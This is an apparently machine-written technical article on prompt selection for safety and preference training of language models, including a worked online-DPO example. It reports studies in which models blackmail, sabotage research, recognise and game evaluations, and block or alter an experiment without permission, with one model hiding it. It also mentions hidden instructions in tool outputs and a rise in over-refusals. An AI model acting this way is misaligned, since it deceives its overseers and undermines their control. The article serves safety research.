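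The system prompt had a large effect in both studies. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, changing it moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, explicit safety instructions cut unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Safety training with a single style of system prompt may therefore produce behaviour that depends on that style.

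Including tools in training doesn't necessarily protect an agent from every danger they bring. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents trained to resist harmful users with agents also trained to resist malicious tool outputs, such as a web page that contains hidden instructions. On a test of malicious outputs, training on harmful users alone helped considerably but left gaps, and training on both did best.

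### Training close to the test and far from it

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to close the gap for Claude. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Claude Sonnet 4, which is quicker to repeat than reinforcement learning, so they are indirect evidence about online preference optimization. The team says it has used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. The difference between the two methods may be small, at least in Gemini, where Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that models with only SFT scored much like the finished versions on safety tests.

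The first attempt used prompts very close to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The team sampled answers, kept about 10,000 in which the model did not take the unethical option, and trained on them. They then improved the answers by adding instructions about ethics and honesty to the system prompt during sampling and removing the instructions before training. In the resulting answers, the model reasoned openly about values instead of just ignoring the unethical option.

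A second dataset moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more widely without human approval. The model has no tools and takes no action, and only gives advice. Claude built this "difficult advice" dataset in stages:

1. Divide the constitution into sections and invent scenarios that test each one.
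2. Draft a prompt for each scenario, then rewrite it to be more realistic.
3. Write an answer under instructions to follow the constitution.
4. Review the conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misaligned actions |
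|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, ordinary good answers, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, better-reasoned answers, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Near-test scenarios, better-reasoned answers, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

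Training on advice to users matched the results of training on data close to the test, using one twenty-eighth of the tokens. In a broader automated assessment, the advice-trained model also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour among the models compared.

Other teams have seen chat training carry over to agentic tests. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar advice conversations, and its behaviour improved on all four of their safety tests, two of which involved tools. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two open Qwen models on single-question conversations. Some runs first trained the models on documents that explained the desired values. Training on both reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training only on conversations, with written-out reasoning,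 reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With up to 80,000 conversations, though, the second model's rate approached zero without the documents.

These results partly weaken the idea that safety training must include agentic prompts. Good behaviour learned from ordinary chat data did not carry over to agentic situations, but training on chat data that explained the reasons for good conduct produced much of the desired improvement there.

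### Better answers mattered more than better prompts

The last two rows of the table separate the effects of prompts and answers. Leaving the prompts unpolished raised the misalignment rate by about one point, within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite of the answers raised it by about 18 points and removed almost all of the dataset's benefit.

In the comparison between advice and near-test scenarios, the advice answers went through the final rewriting, whereas the near-test answers had only the added instructions. When both kinds of answer came from added instructions alone, the advice data reached 19% and the near-test data reached 3%, though the near-test data had roughly ten times as many tokens. The 28-fold saving may therefore come more from the rewriting than from the choice of prompts. A clean test would apply the same rewriting to the answers to both sets of prompts and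 to a set of everyday questions.

The ablation also varied only how polished the prompts were. Even the unpolished ones were about ethical dilemmas, so the result does not show that any prompts would work. However, adding a system prompt that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals did make training on highly ethical answers reduce misalignment more.

A reinforcement-learning experiment at OpenAI supports the emphasis on what training rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a standard training mix with conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests than a model trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mix. These included a test of deception with tools, although the added conversations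 did not train for good behaviour with tools.

The researchers then kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved seven. The prompts evidently mattered little unless the judge rewarded the traits. When it did, even a narrow set of prompts could have broad effects. Training on conversations about health alone improved results on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, including cheating on programming tasks. Training on the full set of conversations also made the model somewhat more cautious, raising refusals in everyday chat from 1.5% to 2.7%.

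For online DPO, this implies that agentic prompts need a judge suited to them. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting near-test answers with the preference model that Anthropic used for ordinary training. This did even worse than the 15% they got by simply checking that the model had resisted temptation, probably because the preference model was poor at judging conduct in such situations. In an online round, the same judge would choose the preferred answer in every pair.

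A judge that only checks the action would also run out of pairs as misaligned actions become rare, as it would with harmful requests that the policy almost always refuses. At a 3% misalignment rate, only 22% of scenarios would yield a pair from eight answers. For the policy to keep learning from these prompts, the judge must also rank answers that take the same action by how good their reasons are.

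The Google DeepMind team tried preference training on its advice data, treating answers written with a description of the desired traits as preferred over answers written without it. Ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely, without making the preferred ones more likely. A bounded version of DPO avoided this but was not consistently better than SFT and was harder to tune. The team used stored pairs, so on-policy answers might have worked better.

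A set of prompts can teach the wrong behaviour even when each prompt is sensible, as happened with the team's early data. To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team collected many unclear requests. The model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because every prompt had called for clarification and none had taught it when to answer directly. Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped with problems of this kind.

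### Adding tools that the model does not need

In one experiment, Anthropic used reinforcement learning and changed the prompts directly. Its standard harmlessness prompts consisted of a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. Anthropic left the user's message unchanged but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which set up a situation where helping might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

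Mixing these versions with the originals made the model improve faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results, which is the safer description. The tools and system prompts changed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped. System prompts may account for much of the improvement, given how strongly they affect tool calls in the studies above.

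This is the most direct evidence that the form of safety prompts affects behaviour beyond them. Changing the form is also easy to try, because a developer can reuse existing harmful requests. But the effect was modest, and these prompts still don't ask the model to act. A model can learn to refuse when tools are present without learning what to do when it discovers a chance to do harm halfway through a legitimate task.

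### When training prompts resemble the test

Training on prompts similar to the test's reduced misaligned actions to 1% but did not improve results on the broader assessment. Such training can make a test misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 100 kinds of situation, and a test covers three of them. Training on those three lowers their rate to 1% but doesn't change the rest, so the average rate is still 19.4%. Another method lowers the rate to 10% everywhere. The first method would score better on the test, although the second prevents far more misbehaviour.

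Among its released models, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios similar to the test.

A model may also learn to recognize when it is being tested. In the system card (safety report) for Haiku 4.5, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it decided against publishing full results for the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model often said that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Anthropic found that model had become more aware of evaluations during post-training.

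A model can behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In the original experiments, described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. A model with a perfect score may therefore have learned only to recognise blackmail tests, rather than not to blackmail people.

Near-test training may not have caused the awareness. Haiku 4.5 can't have read about the scenarios in pretraining, which finished before Anthropic published them. But the scenarios are contrived, and a capable model might recognize them as tests without any special training. Training the same model with and without the near-test prompts would show whether they caused the awareness.

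New scenarios are one way to recover a useful measure. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models work on a fictional AI research project that included an experiment the model might object to. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Across five Claude models, this happened in 39 of 100 runs. The Claude models always told the team, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11.

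These rates don't predict how often models fail in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would provoke failures and developed this one partly against Opus 4.5. With 20 runs per model, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. But the results show that a model could score perfectly on the old test and still take other unauthorized actions.

Prompts from real use offer another check, because they contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' study, 16 of the 53 tests used data from real conversations. The average improvement on these was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, but the difference is a reason not to assume that gains on artificial tests will be as large in real use.

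Kutasov and colleagues still consider training close to a test reasonable for narrow problems, such as a single known jailbreak. It can also work when the test closely matches real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Developers built new tests from those incidents, and OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour once it was back in use. Real use provided a separate check. A team that takes training prompts from its own test needs one too, using situations that played no part in choosing the prompts.

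## Assembling and checking one round's prompts: a worked example

Suppose a team is preparing its third round of online DPO. Its pool holds 300,000 prompts, mostly from real conversations. The batch for this round will have 20,000 prompts: 12,000 fresh random ones, 4,000 targeted ones, 2,000 for safety and 2,000 repeats from earlier rounds. The team samples eight answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. These shares only illustrate the method, and no experiment has shown that they are best.

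### Removing duplicates and test questions

Duplicates come out first. Otherwise, copies of a prompt could end up in both the training set and the set that the team holds back for testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process for pretraining data that would also suit prompts:

1. Compare content hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text, to find exact copies.
2. Compare MinHash signatures, which summarize the short sequences of tokens in a text, to find likely near-copies without comparing every pair.
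3. Confirm the likely near-copies by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

A prompt may have many copies because many users ask the same thing, so the team should record the number of copies before deleting them. Safety prompts should go through only the first step, because a harmless prompt may differ from its harmful partner by only a word or two, and the near-copy steps would delete one of them.

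Next, the team removes prompts that resemble test questions. Training on these prompts inflates test scores. It can also lead developers to keep a worse model because, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) points out, they use the same tests to choose which saved copy to keep.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) counted a training prompt as matching a test question when more than half of the question's tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in the prompt. This caught mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers. They also tried comparing embeddings, but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. They removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset and the 5.4% of a set of WildChat conversations that overlapped with their safety tests.

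The Nemotron developers make a shortlist with both methods, then use a language model to judge each possible match. They tested the judge on altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. It flagged 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, with one false alarm. They removed only about 0.09% of the examples in their post-training data, but these matched 6% of all test questions.

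### Holding prompts back

The team holds out 4,000 prompts before it selects any training prompts. Of these, 2,000 are a random sample from ordinary use. The other 2,000 cover 20 categories of harm, with 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless look-alikes in each. The team also has to remove any rewording of a held-out prompt from the training pool.

The team does not look at a second set of the same size until training ends. It will use the first set to make decisions after every round, so its choices will gradually suit those particular prompts. Lambert and colleagues took the same precaution with benchmarks by not looking at their "unseen" tests while developing the model, though they had no unseen test for safety.

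The number of held-out prompts limits how small a change the team can detect. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the refusal rate measured on 1,000 of them has a standard error of about one percentage point. On the 50 in a single category, the standard error is about four points, so the team can detect only a large change in one category.

### Filling the 20,000 places

The team fills the batch in four steps:

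1. Draw 12,000 fresh prompts at random from the records of real use.
2. Draw another 8,000 candidates, half of them everyday requests and half mathematics and code. Sample eight answers to each, and keep the half of each group whose rewards vary most.
3. Add 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless look-alikes for each category of harm, without applying any difficulty or uncertainty filter.
4. Add 2,000 ordinary prompts from the first two rounds, and sample new answers to them.

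In the second step, the team generates 32,000 answers to prompts that it then discards, adding 20% to the 160,000 answers for the batch itself. The table shows the result, using invented shares of real use. As in the earlier quota example, each category of harm makes up 1 in 100,000 requests.

| | Everyday requests | Mathematics and code | Harmless look-alikes | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
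| Fresh random | 9,600 | 2,280 | 118 | 2 |
| Targeted | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repeated | 1,600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the batch | 66% | 23.4% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Share of real use | 80% | 19% | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| Weight (real use ÷ batch) | 1.21 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.004 |

### Do more prompts on a skill improve that skill?

Mathematics and code get half of the targeted places in this example, on the assumption that practice on a subject improves results in it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption early on by training a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO on 20,000 prompts from one of three sources: the training questions of GSM8K (a school mathematics test), mathematics prompts from various datasets, or UltraFeedback.

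Training on the GSM8K questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to as much as 62%. Most of that gain may not have depended on matching the prompts to the test, because training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts reached 58% with one of the two large reward models. The GSM8K training questions also come from the same source as the test, so the result may be weak evidence of improvement in other kinds of mathematics.

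The benefit depended on the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, both sets of mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts. This smaller model probably scored responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately, in which case adding more of those prompts would only add bad labels.

Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the model's overall performance by mixing mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback while keeping the total number of prompts the same. Average scores fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models, and neither mathematics nor coding improved consistently. When they repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9. This may reflect an unstable run, since the drops in the other four comparisons were much smaller.

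*Olmo 3* reports newer evidence from a single round of DPO on other models' answers. Its developers started with 100,000 prompts sampled almost evenly from their pool, then replaced half with prompts from one subject.

| Prompts | Average of nine tests | Score in the added subject |
|---|---|---|
| Almost even sample | 54.3 | – |
| Half replaced with code | 51.1 | 51.7 on HumanEval+, down from 68.5 |
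| Half replaced with mathematics | 53.3 | 66.4 on MATH, down from 67.3 |
| Half replaced with chat | 53.0 | 44.7 on AlpacaEval 2, down from 45.4 |

In each case, the model got worse at the subject the developers had added. The developers suggest that the gains from DPO depend on how the two answers in a pair differ, which may not be related to the subject of the prompt. The fall in coding is probably less serious than it looks, because the score on LiveCodeBench, another coding test, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. HumanEval+ scores also varied widely in other experiments, dropping to 38.6 when the developers removed a set of miscellaneous prompts.

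The developers also designed nine mixes by hand and report that these did better than random sampling. They chose the final mix by its test results, so some of its lead may be due to luck. Together, these experiments are a reason to keep most of the batch random and to test any extra share for a subject before relying on it.

### Estimating average quality in real use

The batch can also show how good the model's answers are before the update. A plain average would be misleading, because harmful requests are 250 times as common in the batch as in real use. The usual correction gives each prompt an importance weight,

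$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the prompt's frequency in real use and $q(x)$ is its frequency in the batch. If $s_i$ is the score for prompt $i$, the corrected average is $\sum_i w(x_i)s_i\,/\sum_i w(x_i)$. The score has to mean the same thing for every prompt, as a win or loss against the SFT model does. Raw rewards do not qualify, because the reward model can add a different constant for each prompt.

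Suppose the model does well on 90% of everyday requests, 60% of mathematics and code, 80% of look-alikes and 70% of harmful requests. The plain average over the batch is 81%, while the weighted average is 84%.

Weights can make an estimate unreliable if some of them are very large. If a kind of request made up 1% of real use but only two of the 20,000 prompts, each of the two would have a weight of 100. The random share prevents this. Let $a$ be the fraction of the batch that comes at random from real use, and let $g(x)$ be the distribution of everything else. Then

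$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{a\,p(x)+(1-a)\,g(x)}\le\frac{p(x)}{a\,p(x)}=\frac{1}{a}.$$

With 12,000 random prompts out of 20,000, $a$ is 0.6 and no weight can exceed 1.67. Hesterberg (1995) introduced this method in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* and usually set $a$ between 0.1 and 0.5. For large samples, the variance of the corrected average is at most $1/a$ times that of a purely random sample of the same size, so the standard error in this example is at most 29% larger. But a high $a$ leaves fewer places for rare requests, as *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) notes.

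The weights in the table correct the mix of categories, but not the selection of prompts within each category. The targeting step favours mathematics prompts whose answers vary in quality, and these may be harder than average. A more exact calculation gives a weight of 0.57 to mathematics prompts that the step would keep and 1.42 to those it would discard. The team can tell the two groups apart because it has already scored eight answers to each prompt.

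The model may also score too well on repeated prompts, since it has trained on them before. Leaving them out raises $a$ to two thirds and lowers the limit on the weights to 1.5. Where many users asked the same question, the weight should be multiplied by the recorded number of copies.

The bound applies only if the random prompts follow $p(x)$. If they come from public datasets, the corrected average describes those datasets, which may differ from what users ask. A team that wants a simpler estimate can average over the 12,000 random prompts alone, but this ignores the other 8,000.

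### Why these weights do not belong in the training loss

Using the same weights in training would defeat the purpose of the safety share. The batch contains 1,002 harmful requests, each with a weight of 0.004, so together they would influence the loss about as much as four ordinary prompts, even though the team would have generated and judged about 8,000 answers to them. The update would cover more kinds of harm than four random harmful requests could, but the average push towards safe answers would be no stronger.

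Harmful requests are rare, so they should have little weight in an estimate of average quality. The batch has a quota for them because they should have more weight in training.

### Checks after the update

After the update, the team compares the new model with the previous one on the same held-out prompts, so that any constant the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels out.

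| Check | Measurement | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by category | Change in reward on held-out prompts, separately for each category | The average rises while one category falls |
| General ability | Tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding in which the model writes out its answers | Scores fall while the judge's win rate rises |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Share of the 1,000 held-out look-alikes that the model refuses | Refusals rise for look-alikes as well as harmful requests |
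| Answer diversity | Differences among eight answers to the same prompt | Near-identical answers, and more prompts that yield no pair |
| Prompt mix | Topics, languages and lengths in each batch, compared with real use | A topic's share grows every round without anyone having planned it |

An overall average can hide a complete failure in one category. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) demonstrates such a failure with a model built to act as either of two characters, each of which answers one type of question and refuses the other. Reinforcement learning on one type favours the character that answers it, so performance on the other type gets worse. In one version, which used reading comprehension and school science questions, performance on the type left out of training fell to zero in every run. The model was designed to fail this way, so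 the experiment shows that such a collapse is possible but not how common it is.

Reward on the training prompts is a poor substitute for these checks. In the reinforcement-learning stage of *Olmo 3*, training on a single subject earned a higher training reward than training on a mix, but the model trained on the mix did at least as well on tests. When a model trained only on precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, its chat answers got worse as it improved at that skill, a trade-off that mixed training avoided.

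The results for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes need to be read together. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, the safety score on disguised harmful requests rose from 23.4 after SFT to 39.0 in the final model. The score on harmless look-alikes hardly changed, from 99.1 to 98.8, so the improvement did not come from refusing more of everything.

For tasks with checkable answers, the team can measure diversity by comparing the success rate of single attempts with the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. If the single-attempt rate rises while the 32-attempt rate falls, the model has become more consistent but no longer finds some solutions it used to find. In *Olmo 3*, DPO improved results even when the model had 32 attempts, so preference training doesn't always reduce useful variety.

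The prompt mix can drift even when the number of prompts in each category is fixed. For example, the targeting step might gradually replace cooking questions with logic puzzles if both count as everyday requests. Grouping the prompts by topic within each category would reveal this.

With 20 categories of harm and two kinds of prompt in each, the team makes 40 comparisons per round. At the usual 5% significance level, about two will look like real changes by chance. The team should therefore sample new answers and, if possible, add more prompts before acting on a surprising result in one category.

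### Testing the selection rule itself

These checks can show that a round went well, but not that the targeted prompts helped. For that, the team needs to train at least three versions of the model from the same starting point. The other 16,000 prompts stay the same, and only the use of the 8,000 candidates changes:

- train on the 4,000 candidates whose rewards vary most;
- train on a random 4,000 of the candidates;
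- train on all 8,000 candidates.

The first two versions use the same number of training pairs, so comparing them shows whether the rule picks better prompts than chance. The first and third require the same amount of generation and scoring, because the team has to generate and score responses to all 8,000 candidates before it can rank the prompts. If the first version does no better than the third, the team's only gain from discarding the other 4,000 is a slightly shorter update.

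If people supply the labels, the rule has to choose prompts before anyone labels them, and a fair comparison gives each method the same number of labels. Oh and colleagues kept labels and updates equal but not computing time. This favored targeting, because a run on random prompts with the same computing time could have generated many more answers.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on their 70-billion-parameter model with three seeds, the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. At that level of variation, the difference between two versions' averages, with three runs each, has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a one-point gain could easily be luck. Their 8-billion-parameter model varied much less, so a team should measure the variation in its own setup before deciding how many runs it needs.

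Finally, a judge not used in training should compare the finished models, so that reward hacking doesn't decide the result. Preferably, people should also compare the models by reading a sample of their answers. If the judge is a language model, it should compare each pair of answers in both orders, because such judges can favour an answer for its position. The Nemotron developers do this when they use a language model to compare several attempts at the same task.
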